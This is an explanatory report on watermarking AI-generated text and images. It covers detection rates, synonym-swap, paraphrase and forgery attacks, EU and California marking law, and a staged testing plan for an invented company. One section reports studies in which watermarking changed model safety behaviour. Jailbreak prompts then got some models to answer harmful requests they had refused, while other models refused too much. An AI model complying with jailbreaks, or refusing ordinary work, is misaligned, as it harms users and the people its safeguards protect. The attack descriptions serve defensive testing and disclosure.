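In August, Anthropic promised to offer a watermark detection service soon. By November it was giving access only to approved organisations, such as regulators and researchers. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted on 20 November that most people still couldn't test a text for the watermark.

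### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that textGrain is on by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, and that developers elsewhere can choose it for some models.

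Xiang Li, the first author of the technical report, explained the design in an interview with 樊 (2026) for the Chinese science newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30. The two words remain equally likely across all keys, but any one key makes one word more likely, and the detector looks for that bias.

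The designers measure the cost in entropy, which describes how open a choice is. For a choice between options with probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. If a watermark shifts the odds to 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, a loss of 0.12 bits. Some older watermarks remove the whole bit because the key and the preceding words fully determine the choice, so a user who repeats a request may get the same answer. With textGrain, the developer limits how much entropy the watermark may remove. A higher limit makes the watermark easier to detect but the model's answers less varied.

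Li also told 樊 that the method works in any language, but that settings tuned on English can't be carried over to Chinese without adjustment. A company that sells its model in forty languages therefore can't rely on testing in only one.

### What synonym swaps do to textGrain

*AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* (Desmarais, IEEE Spectrum) reports OpenAI's tests of its watermark detector. OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag about one in 100 unmarked passages. On answers to psychology questions, it caught about 80 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens (some 150 words) and 95 per cent of those of 400 tokens. *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* (Cybernews) adds that detection is considerably worse for mathematics and recipes.

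In a further test, the detector caught 92 per cent of 400-token passages before editing, 66 per cent after OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and 17 per cent after it replaced a quarter.

It may seem odd that changing one word in ten does so much damage. Li's explanation is that the watermark at each position depends on the tokens before it, so one changed word can disturb several positions. Suppose each score depends on the word itself and the four before it. If the swaps fall at random, a score survives a 10 per cent swap only when all five words do, which happens 0.9⁵ or 59 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent, only 24 per cent of the scores survive. (Five is an illustration and may not be textGrain's number.)

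A teacher or editor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. If a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent checks 1,000 watermarked texts and 10,000 written by people, it wrongly flags 100 of the human texts, however heavily anyone has edited the watermarked ones.

| Marked texts | Marked texts flagged | Marked texts missed | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
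|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 920 | 80 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% of words swapped | 660 | 340 | 100 | 87% |
| 25% of words swapped | 170 | 830 | 100 | 63% |

These shares also depend on how common AI text is. If only 100 of the texts were marked, and the detector and its setting stayed the same, 48 per cent of the flags would be correct without editing and 15 per cent after the heavier swap. A publisher who receives little AI text would therefore accuse more innocent writers than guilty ones.

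OpenAI could cut the false flags from 100 to 10 by raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. If the detector's scores followed a bell curve and editing shifted it without changing its width, detection would fall from 92 to about 74 per cent on unedited text, from 66 to 36 after the lighter swap, and from 17 to 4 after the heavier one. This is a rough estimate, and Gowal and colleagues found such assumptions misleading for images. But it suggests that OpenAI would have to miss many more edited texts to protect human writers much better.

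Replacing a fixed share of words with synonyms is a static test. Nothing in the reported results suggests that OpenAI targeted the words that carried the watermark signal. An attacker who did should need fewer swaps to weaken the watermark as much, so 17 per cent is better read as a result for untargeted editing than as the worst case.

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) reports similar tests of SynthID-Text against four kinds of edit: paraphrasing, synonym swaps, mixing marked text with other text, and translation into another language and back. The damage from translation varied with the quality of the translation program. Because the tools that ordinary people use keep changing, a company has to repeat even a static test from time to time.

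### Paraphrasers trained against a known watermark

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker who want to remove a text watermark and don't have its secret key. A non-adaptive attacker uses a general-purpose paraphraser, a model that rewords text. An adaptive attacker knows the watermark's algorithm and trains a paraphraser against it, as Diaa and colleagues did in 2025.

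The attacker in that work needs the published design and some computing power. Like an attacker on an image watermark, she can practise with a stand-in key.

Aremu and colleagues used both kinds of paraphraser to test the red-and-green watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, an open model. They took 100 requests that were prone to misuse and attacked each answer five times. They also compared three ways of choosing the watermark's settings: a standard recommendation, a random search, and an AI agent that revised the settings after seeing test results. This table shows how often the detector still flagged the text, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

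| How the settings were chosen | After general paraphraser | After trained paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two standard settings | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Random search | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| AI agent | 17.0% | 13.8% |

The detector caught 97.5 per cent of unparaphrased texts marked with the agent's settings, in a test that covered a wider set of requests. So paraphrasing removed most of the marks whichever settings the provider used.

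The trained paraphraser did little better than the general one, and slightly worse in the middle row. The general paraphraser had already removed so many of the marks that the trained one had little room to improve. Adaptive training should matter more against a watermark that survives ordinary paraphrasing, so the small differences in this table don't show that such a watermark would withstand a trained paraphraser. The figures don't apply to SynthID-Text or textGrain, which work differently.

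Before running the search, Aremu and colleagues set a minimum detection rate of 50 per cent after paraphrasing. No setting reached it, so their system kept the best one and recorded the failure. This is good practice because it shows the shortfall to the people who decide on release.

### Adding rounds to the tournament

In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (ICLR 2026), Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that SynthID-Text's mean score, the plain average that the detector computes, becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds, or layers, increases. They then built an attack that exploits this weakness, which they say completely breaks the watermark.

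A small calculation shows how extra rounds can hurt. By the later rounds, most of the remaining candidates are often the same word, so the winners' scores are close to coin tosses. Suppose the first three rounds produce an average score of 0.7 and later ones produce 0.5. For a text of $T$ words and a tournament of $m$ rounds, the total exceeds what chance would give by $0.2 \times 3T$, and the standard deviation of the total is about $0.5\sqrt{mT}$. The excess in standard deviations is therefore

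$$z = \frac{0.6\,T}{0.5\sqrt{mT}} = 1.2\sqrt{\frac{T}{m}}$$

With 100 words and 3 rounds, $z$ is about 6.9. With 30 rounds it is 2.2, below the threshold of 3.1 for a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The signal is still in the text, but the 27 extra rounds add only noise to the plain average.

Omidi and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't see inside the system. She does know the published design, though, and without it she would have no reason to look at the number of rounds. The result applies to detectors that use the mean score. A detector that gives more weight to the informative rounds should hold up better, and a company can switch to one even for text it has already released. Anthropic doesn't say in its August article which score it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack affects Claude.

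### Forging a text watermark

MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) described researchers who had copied the rules of five red-and-green watermarks closely enough to tamper with them. They had ordinary access to the watermarked model and didn't need the key. They sent the model many prompts and compared its answers with normal text to estimate which words the watermark favoured. Someone with such an estimate can forge the watermark by writing text with unusually many favoured words, or remove it by using unusually few.

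SynthID-Text's rules are harder to learn, because the scores change with the preceding text and a forger has to see the same short phrases many times. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, showed that outsiders can detect whether a model uses SynthID-Text. It also examined whether attacks that steal the rules allow forgery and removal. A company can test its watermark against such attacks by giving one red team as many queries as a paying customer could afford, and a second team the same number of queries plus the watermark's design.

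As with images, a forger can also edit text that carries a genuine mark, for instance by changing the dose in a model's advice about a medicine. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, describes this as a general dilemma, because marks that survive substantial editing allow this kind of forgery, while marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove. Signed metadata, for example, is hard to forge but is lost when someone copies the text into an email.

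Aremu and colleagues describe a partial defence against forgers who learn from marked examples. The company uses several secret keys at random and accepts a text as its own only if exactly one key detects the mark. A forger who can't tell which examples came from which key will tend to imitate several keys at once, and the detector will reject the result. With $K$ keys, and if the detection results for the keys are independent and equally likely, the forger's chance of success on each attempt is at most

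$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{K-1}$$

This bound is 50 per cent for two keys and 42 per cent for four, and it never falls below about 37 per cent however many keys the company adds. It holds no matter how many examples the forger collects, which is a gain. But a forger who can make several attempts may well get one through, so the company would need other protection too. The scheme also would not catch the edited medicine page, which carries one genuine mark.

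### Why false flags can be worse than removal

A false flag or a forged watermark creates evidence against a particular person, whereas removing a watermark leaves text that looks ordinary and accuses no one. Suppose 500 students each write 20 essays a year without AI. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector wrongly flags about 100 of the 10,000 essays. If the errors were independent, each student would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, and about 90 students would have to defend work they wrote themselves.

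Simon Cole, a professor who studies forensic science, told New University that people accused on the basis of a watermark may have no access to the detector, so they can't reproduce or test the result. Restricting access hinders attackers, but it also keeps innocent writers from checking the evidence against them. Cole thinks courts could use watermark results but should demand independent evidence of the detector's accuracy.

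Readers can also draw a false conclusion about a person when a detector is right that a model generated the wording. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the text she hands in will be fully watermarked, even though the ideas and argument are hers. Someone who wants to discredit a whistle-blower could have a model reword her letter, then circulate the watermarked version and invite people to check it.

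In some settings, watermark removal does more harm than false flags. A platform that wants to label mass-produced propaganda, for example, is harmed mainly by what it misses and may tolerate a few wrong labels. For a university, false flags are the greater concern. It makes sense for a company to state false positive and forgery limits that suit the most sensitive use it permits, and to refuse to support uses that need stricter limits.

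Testers should also look for human-written texts that are unusually likely to trigger the detector. If a song repeats its chorus eight times, a chorus that scores high by chance can push the whole song over the threshold, unless the detector counts each repeated phrase only once. Legal forms and church liturgies could cause the same problem.

### When a watermark changes what a model refuses

A text watermark intervenes in every word choice, including the first words of a refusal. The security company Lasso Security published a test of this effect, *The Provenance Tax*, in September 2026. Playtech's *Un watermark AI poate schimba comportamentul modelelor* reports that the researcher, Andrea Siposova, ran Hugging Face's version of SynthID-Text on six open-weight models and compared their answers to dangerous requests with the watermark on and off. She used the "non-distortionary" setting,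 which is meant to leave the model's word choices unchanged on average.

Watermarking made little difference to how models responded to plainly worded dangerous requests, according to Computertrends' *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*. It made a larger difference when the requests came with text designed to make the model ignore its safety rules. Some models then answered requests that they had refused without the watermark. Lasso calls adding such text prompt injection, but as Computertrends describes it, it is closer to a jailbreak.

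Blanco's *Watermarking IA* (2026) reports that churn in Gemma-3-27b, an open model from Google, rose from 6.0 to 23.5 per cent under prompt injection. Churn is the share of cases in which the model's behaviour changed. The largest rise in compliance with harmful requests was 12.5 percentage points. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a hosting company's summary, and Blanco counts seven models where Lasso counts six.

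Many individual outcomes can change even when the total barely moves, so a tester who compares only totals would miss most of the changes. If, out of 100 dangerous requests, a watermark makes a model answer 12 that it used to refuse and refuse 12 that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same while 24 per cent of the outcomes change. Computertrends describes something similar for tool use. Accuracy on a standard test fell for six of seven models, though not dramatically, and some calls that had previously failed now worked.

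Some outcomes change even without a watermark, because a model can answer the same request differently on two runs. The proper control is to run the unmarked model twice and count how many outcomes change. Lasso made a related comparison and found that, on some models, adding the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choices are).

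The effect also depended on the secret key, which fits how the tournament works. Suppose an unmarked model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time. Averaged over thousands of keys, a non-distortionary watermark should leave that rate about the same. But a company may use a single key for millions of users, and with that key the opening words of the reply may be nearly the same every time. Most keys would then make the model refuse nearly every time, but some would make it answer nearly every time. An attacker who found a request that the model answered under the company's key could share it, and it would keep working until the company changed the key or the model.

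Lasso didn't test Claude. Anthropic's models had different refusal training, and some run behind filters that don't depend on the model's own refusal, so the effect could be smaller or absent. Neither Google nor Anthropic seems to have replied publicly to the study. Anthropic reported in August that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. Those checks are sensible, but a model can write equally well and still refuse less often.

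*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) gave earlier evidence of the problem, from tests of two watermarks on several models. Some models became more helpful and less safe, while others began to refuse too much. Because the effect depended on the model, a company can't rely on results from someone else's model.

A company needs to test its safeguards with the watermark switched on, using the key and settings it will use at release. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reports advice to retest whenever the watermark, its configuration or its key changes. The red team should develop new attacks against the watermarked model, because replaying jailbreaks that worked on the unwatermarked one would miss any that work only with the watermark.

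Testers need many requests to detect a small change in how often a model gives harmful answers. If a watermark doubled the rate from 2 to 4 per cent, they would need about 1,100 independent requests with the watermark and 1,100 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Automated attacks can generate that many requests, though people may have to check the apparent successes.

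Because the model's behavior depends on the watermark key, replacing a leaked key also takes longer. The company wants to replace it the same day but doesn't yet know how the model behaves with the new one. It can prepare by testing several spare keys before release and securely storing those that pass.

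## Making adaptive testing part of a watermark's release

A spare watermark key is useful only if someone tested it before the first key leaked. Most of a watermark's other tests also lose much of their value after release, so a company has to schedule them in advance, pay for them, and give someone the authority to stop the release. European Union law now sets part of that schedule.

### What European law requires

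Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it. The marks must be effective, interoperable (usable across different companies' systems), robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. According to the European Commission's web page on the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that the rules also bind companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

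Article 50 doesn't explain how to test a mark, but the code, which six independent experts published on 10 June 2026, gives some guidance. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that a company may decline to sign the code, but must then show in some other way that it meets Article 50.

The text of the code, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, gives three words fixed meanings. Anything signatories "will" do is compulsory for them. Anything they are "encouraged" to do or "may" do is voluntary. The main rules on detectors and testing are these:

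| Subject | Compulsory for signatories | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the detector (Measure 2.1) | Offer free detection, to the general public if the public may see the content | Limit text detectors to verified experts while they remain unreliable |
| Robustness (Measure 3.3) | Withstand ordinary edits as far as feasible; assess resistance to copying, removal, regeneration and modification | Limit queries; update the list of threats often |
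| Testing (Commitment 4) | Test before release and regularly afterwards, in realistic conditions; document the process; correct faults | Bring in outside experts to attack the mark; test under a regulator's supervision |

A signatory therefore has to consider deliberate attacks, but its own staff can carry out all the tests. It also decides which attacks count as plausible, and until recognised benchmarks exist, it may use its own benchmarks. The code calls for low error rates but gives no figure. A signatory could run one ready-made regeneration attack, record the result and argue that it had complied.

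Another weakness of Measure 3.3 is that signatories measure resistance to attack by whether their system can detect tampering with a mark. That suits forgery and altered payloads, but a clean removal leaves no mark to inspect. The measure also calls for the same error rates as in their ordinary tests, so the sensible reading is that signatories should report how many attacked images the detector still flags and how many forgeries it accepts.

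They should report these separately for each kind of mark, even though the code judges all of a company's marks together. Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to strip, and a combined score could hide that an attacker only has to strip the metadata and then defeat the watermark.

Who handles enforcement depends on the product. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* explains that the Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most others. No fine or formal proceeding under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December 2026, only days after the grace period ended, so nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities will interpret "robust".

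California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the two very similar. But as the legislature passed it in 2024, the California act applies only to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and its marking rules cover images, video and audio but not text. Providers must offer a free public detector, though they may restrict access to deal with demonstrable security risks. They must also make the hidden mark permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The act doesn't require adversarial testing, but without it a company would probably struggle to show that its mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove.

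### An invented company and its budget

These laws leave a company to decide whom to hire as attackers, what access to give them and which results are good enough. Fernhill, a company invented for this report along with all its figures, illustrates how a company might make these decisions. It has 120 employees and 800,000 monthly users, who generate 400,000 images a day. Its images already carry signed metadata and a watermark licensed from a supplier, and it has now designed its own watermark. It has set aside $240,000 for testing and has fourteen weeks until release.

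| Stage | Attackers | Time | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on paper | Two engineers and an outside cryptographer | 1 week | $15,000 |
| Attack on the prototype | Three engineers | 4 weeks | $60,000 |
| Outside attacks | Six teams | 4 weeks | $90,000 |
| Fixes and retest | Three new teams | 5 weeks | $45,000 |
| Bounty | Anyone | Six months after release | $30,000 |

Before the first week, Fernhill writes down its pass marks and what it will do if the watermark misses them. If the watermark wrongly flags too many ordinary pictures or anyone can forge it, Fernhill won't release it. If attackers can remove it too easily, Fernhill will release it to fewer customers or make a weaker claim about it.

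### Attacks on paper and on the prototype

Before Fernhill trains the networks, reviewers read the design and attack it on paper. They list what an attacker could see, what she could make the system do, and the assumptions behind each part. The designers would do this fastest, but an outsider is more likely to question the design, so Fernhill uses both.

They find two faults without running any code. The planned public detector would show a score to two decimal places, which would guide an attacker. The photo editor would also put the standard AI mark on a genuine photograph that someone had only brightened. Fernhill drops the public score and gives edited photographs a different payload. Both changes take a day or two. If the second fault had been found after release, thousands of genuine photographs could already have carried a misleading mark.

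Three engineers who didn't design the watermark then attack a prototype. They get the trained networks, the training data and unlimited use of the detector. Fernhill starts with them, rather than with outsiders who know much less, because engineers with full knowledge find more faults per week, and faults are easier to fix at this stage. The drawback is that their attacks are less realistic. Fernhill freezes the prototype for the four weeks of testing so that everyone knows which version the results apply to. The designers dislike this because they have to wait to try their improvements.

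The engineers find that a mark copied from one image to another still sets off the detector 31 per cent of the time, and that small rotations often hide the mark. Fernhill can retrain the detector to handle rotations after release, so it focuses mostly on the copying fault, which is in the encoder.

### Outsiders with different access

Fernhill next hires six outside teams and assigns two to each of three levels of access. The first pair gets what any member of the public will have, which is published images and 1,000 queries to a detector that returns yes or no. The second pair also gets the full design and training recipe, but not the trained networks. The third pair gets the access of a business customer. They can run the encoder on their own pictures and make 100,000 queries, but they don't see the design.

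Fernhill could save money by using one team and giving it public access first, then the design and the encoder. Public access has to come first because a team can't forget the design once it has read it. Separate teams cost more, but they bring different ideas, and the team at the second level won't have already spent three weeks on an approach that failed at the first.

The differences between levels also help Fernhill decide what to do. If only the business customers succeed, it can keep the encoder private. If the teams with the design do much better than those without it, a leaked design document would make attacks much more effective. If the public teams succeed, restricting access won't help much.

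Fernhill also has to decide whether the teams may publish. A permanent ban protects the company but deters academics, who need to publish, and makes a good result look less credible. Fernhill lets the teams publish their success rates at release and their methods six months later, with a longer delay if a method would let people forge watermarks.

### Fixing, retesting and deciding

Fernhill retrains its encoder, replays the old attacks and hires three new teams, one for each level of access, because the earlier teams' attacks have shaped the fix. In this table of invented results, the removal figures come from the most successful team at each level:

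| Measure | Pass mark | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked images flagged after everyday edits | at least 98% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Unmarked images wrongly flagged | at most 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Still flagged after removal attack, public access | at least 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Still flagged after removal attack, design known | at least 60% | 52% | 71% |
| Still flagged after removal attack, business customer | at least 60% | 19% | 41% |
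| Copied marks accepted on other pictures | at most 0.2% | 31% | 0.11% |
| Teams that forged a mark by any method | none | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The revised watermark fails against business customers, so Fernhill puts it on images from its own website but doesn't let other companies run the encoder. The head of sales, who has two customers waiting, proposes lowering the pass mark from 60 to 40 per cent. Nobody can prove that 60 was the right number, and a pass mark set early may be a bad one. But if Fernhill changes it now, the company will no longer know whether there is any result it would reject. It decides to keep the pass mark at 60 per cent for this version and reconsider it before the next.

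The last row of the table, where all three teams failed to forge the mark, is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 63 per cent of such teams could forge it, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all three failed. Fernhill relies more on the copying test, which used 10,000 pairs of pictures but covers only one method of forgery. Fernhill releases the watermark knowing that an unfamiliar method might work.

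If the watermark had failed the forgery test, Fernhill could have kept using its supplier's watermark, which the code permits, or delayed the generator. It couldn't have released the generator in the EU with only metadata while it worked on a better watermark, because the code generally requires two layers of marking for images. A company without a watermark supplier might have to choose between using a weak watermark and not launching.

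### Who may use the detector

An open detector lets a journalist check a picture before publishing it, and lets independent testers find out whether the company's claims are true. It also tells attackers which attempts have worked. Suppose an edit removes the watermark only 5 per cent of the time, but an attacker can produce many random variants of the edit, each with an independent 5 per cent chance. Without a detector, she has to pick one variant and hope. With 50 queries, she finds a variant that works with probability

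$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

or 92 per cent. The detector has turned a poor attack into a good one.

If each account is limited to ten queries a day, the attacker's chance of success on the first day falls from 92 to 40 per cent, but using five accounts brings it back to 92 per cent. A rate limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. Asking for a phone number or payment card makes this harder, but will also drive away some honest users.

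Under the code, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Even a cent per query would add 50 cents per image to the cost of this attack. But the fee must be proportionate to the detector's running costs, so the provider can't set it high just to deter attackers.

A company can also limit its answers to yes or no. This gives an attacker less information than a score would, but it also hides from a journalist whether the result was clear or borderline. The code lets companies show which part of a picture is marked, which helps picture editors but probably helps someone trying to erase the mark even more. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to offer detailed results in tiers, though mainly to avoid confusing the public.

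Gowal and colleagues describe a way to decide which images should get a clear answer. They keep a reserve of images whose status they know, and for each uploaded image they calculate

$$p = \frac{1+m}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of unmarked images in the reserve and $m$ is how many of them score at least as high as the upload. If the detector flags an image only when $p$ is 0.001 or less, its average false positive rate stays at or below 0.1 per cent. This takes at least 999 unmarked images, because with fewer $p$ can never get that low. A similar comparison with marked images shows when the company can reasonably rule out a mark, and the detector declines to judge images that fit neither group.

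The company can update the reserve without retraining the detector. But the calculation assumes that uploaded images resemble those in the reserve, and an attacker will deliberately make images that don't.

The public display can also give one answer for "unclear" and "not found". OpenAI's image verification tool does roughly this. When it finds no mark, it gives no definite conclusion, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A combined answer is less likely to mislead the public and gives an attacker slightly less information.

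Vetted access gives the detector only to organisations that the company has checked. It is the strongest of the three controls against anonymous attackers, but it shuts out most people, including students accused of using AI. An accused student might ask for the underlying algorithm, but Simon Cole says in New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) that companies may refuse on the grounds that it is a trade secret. An independent body could check texts for students in this position. The code already requires companies to offer a signed, timestamped copy of each result that identifies the file, so both sides could at least agree on what the detector had found.

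| Control | What it makes harder | Cost to honest users | How an attacker may get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Trying many variants | Newsrooms and researchers run out of checks | Opens more accounts |
| Coarse answers | Improving a failed attempt step by step | No indication of how strong the evidence is | Makes more queries, or practises on a copy |
| Vetted access | Anonymous attacks | Most people can't check anything | Borrows or steals an approved account |

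The code requires signatories to give regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and civil society groups free access with no limit on volume, so someone who steals a university's login could make unlimited queries. The company can still watch for odd behaviour, such as thousands of uploads overnight, and suspend the login.

A company might also look for long runs of nearly identical images, which suggest that someone is adjusting an attack. But the code's privacy rules forbid keeping copies of uploads after the check. They allow limited traffic logs for security, but it isn't clear whether those logs could include a fingerprint of each image. A company should ask its lawyers before relying on this method.

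For images, the code doesn't really allow a closed detector, since the public may see them. Fernhill offers a public page that gives a combined answer and allows 20 checks a day, and it shows scores only to vetted organisations. For text, a company can justify limiting access to vetted users for now, because the detectors make too many mistakes for casual use. The code requires the company to lift this restriction when better detectors become standard.

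### Removal tools that nobody could check

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, nobody outside the company had the detector. Within days, developers were sharing tools to remove the watermark, The Indian Express reports. The most popular, by Guillaume Meyer, drew more than 100 contributors. The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* adds that American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 per cent in a week.

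As The Indian Express points out, nobody could be certain that Meyer's tool worked until Anthropic released its detector. Until then, neither developers nor users could tell which tools worked. Another developer's tool was said to remove invisible characters, among other things, although Anthropic says its watermark doesn't add any.

The closed detector probably slowed these developers down. With open access, a hundred contributors could have tested every change to the tool and kept those that helped. People who wanted to pass off Claude's writing as their own also had to accept some risk that the tool had failed.

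But the same secrecy meant that everyone else, including teachers, couldn't tell whether the watermark had become worthless within a week, and Anthropic had little evidence to offer if someone claimed that it had. Outsiders could have tried the tools on the open-source version of SynthID-Text with their own key. That would have been a useful test of the published design, though Claude's settings may differ.

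Anthropic could have settled how well the popular tools remove its watermark by running them on a few thousand passages and publishing the detection rates. Vetted researchers could do the same now, and their results would be more credible than the company's. The tools' developers would learn only one detection rate per tool, far less than they would learn by querying the detector themselves. A headline such as "this tool removes 95 per cent of marks" could still serve as an advertisement. To avoid this, researchers could publish the range across all the tools and send the individual results to the company.

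### Release in stages, then pay for bad news

Gowal and colleagues distinguish three ways to deploy a watermark. A company can run the encoder only for its own products, offer it to other companies as a service, or publish it. Each option gives outsiders more access than the one before, so a cautious company can go through them in that order and stop at any point. Gowal and colleagues also warn that publishing one version can make a similar private version easier to attack, because attackers can practise on the public one.

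For the first four weeks, Fernhill puts the new watermark on only 5 per cent of its images and keeps the supplier's on the rest. If someone finds a serious fault in that time, 560,000 images will carry the weak mark instead of 11.2 million. The trial is also worth running because it catches ordinary faults, such as an image format that the encoder damages. The argument for releasing to everyone at once is that a small trial may not attract skilled attackers, so four weeks without a reported attack would prove little.

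The detector needs its own timetable. Fernhill can delay giving vetted organisations detailed results, but it has promised under the code to let the public check its images from the start.

After the trial, Fernhill opens a bounty. It waited until after release, though flaws found then are harder to fix, because a public bounty on an unreleased watermark gives hostile attackers a head start and the six hired teams had already done much of the same work. The bounty pays $10,000 for a working forgery and $3,000 for a removal method that costs less than a dollar an image, the limit in Fernhill's claim. Forgery earns more because it does more harm and fewer people will try it.

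To avoid arguments over what counts, Fernhill runs each submitted program itself on 1,000 fresh images and has people judge the quality. It also promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. A $3,000 reward won't tempt somebody who can earn more by selling the method, so an unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence that no method exists.

In the third month, a participant submits a program that removes the watermark from nine in ten images for four cents each. By then, about 36 million images carry the watermark. It had met every requirement for public release, but Fernhill's tests had missed this attack.

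### When an attack works or a key leaks

Fernhill now has to decide when to tell people. Waiting for a fix, as software companies often do before disclosing a flaw, makes less sense here because no fix will strengthen the marks on the 36 million images already in circulation. An early notice may encourage imitators, but until Fernhill publishes one, newsrooms will keep believing that an image without a mark probably didn't come from Fernhill. Fernhill takes two weeks to check whether it can improve the detector, then publishes a notice. If the attack had forged the mark, Fernhill should have warned people the same day, because someone might already be relying on a false detection.

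The notice gives the affected versions, the success rate, the cost per image and the date Fernhill confirmed the attack, but not how the attack works. It advises people to give less weight to a missing mark and says positive results are as reliable as before.

Fernhill then needs a new encoder. It could release a small correction quickly or wait several months for a better design. The quick correction would protect new images sooner but add another kind of mark to detect. Fernhill avoids a hurried release by putting the supplier's watermark back on new images in the meantime. It can't abandon the old marks, because the code requires any replacement detector to still recognise content that the company marked earlier.

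A leaked key is harder to handle under that rule, because Fernhill still has to detect marks made with it, including forged ones. The company can add a warning that other people can now make this mark. A store of fingerprints could help expose the forgeries if it still covers the old images. But the code allows such stores only as a supplement and requires that fingerprints be kept for a limited time, so those of the oldest images may be gone when the company needs them.

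A company should write its plan for withdrawing a key before release. It should name the person who can withdraw the key at night or on a holiday, prepare the wording of the warning, and practise the key change on a test system. Fernhill's first rehearsal takes nine hours, mostly because only two employees can log in to the key server and one is on a flight.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

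Outsiders can judge a company's testing only from what it publishes. This table compares one watermark from each of three large companies:

| | Google's SynthID-Image | OpenAI's textGrain | Anthropic's text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Paper on the general method; trained networks secret | Technical report | A version of the published SynthID-Text |
| Detection after simple edits | Figures for the version offered to partners | Figures for synonym swaps | General statements |
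| Tests by its own red team | Kinds of attack, no success rates | No results reported | No results reported |
| Detector | Open to the public | Approved researchers and organisations | Approved organisations and some business customers |

OpenAI has published the most useful figures on text watermarks, including some that make its product look bad. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* quotes the company as saying that the watermark's limitations contributed to its decision to give access first to approved researchers and expert organisations. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ воведува невидлив воден жиг за текст генериран со „AI*, a report in Macedonian, says that OpenAI also plans to release textGrain's source code so that others can test it.

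Publishing the design has already allowed some outside scrutiny without access to OpenAI's key or detector. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses the method mathematically and concludes that limiting the key's influence on word choice weakens the evidence available to a detector. It also examines whether a detector that adds up a score for each word will find the mark whenever detection is possible, including in heavily edited text.

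OpenAI uses Google's SynthID alongside signed metadata for images. In its announcement, OpenAI says the watermark can survive changes such as screenshots, but gives no results from deliberate attacks. Anthropic has been open about what its text watermark can't do, but by December 2026 it hadn't published detection rates for edited text.

None of the three seems to have published a success rate for adaptive attacks on these watermarks. Anthropic did publish the number of attempts, hours and successes in tests of the classifiers that guard against weapons questions, so it knows how to report such tests. People will use watermark results to accuse students and discredit pictures, so they need to know how often those results can be wrong, even though this may seem less urgent than keeping someone from learning how to make a weapon.

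### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

A company with five employees can't spend $240,000 on tests, so the code lets a small provider rely on tests its supplier has already run. That is probably the best choice for most small companies, since a widely used watermark can attract more skilled testers than any of them could hire. The small company should still check the watermark on its own images and at its own threshold, and ask for the results of adaptive attacks before signing the contract.

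The drawback of sharing is that if hundreds of companies use one watermark, an attack on it may work against all of them, so attackers have more reason to look for one. A small company that insists on its own design can still afford to spend a week working out attacks on paper and to hire one outside team to attack the watermark. A company that can't afford this much testing should use a shared watermark.

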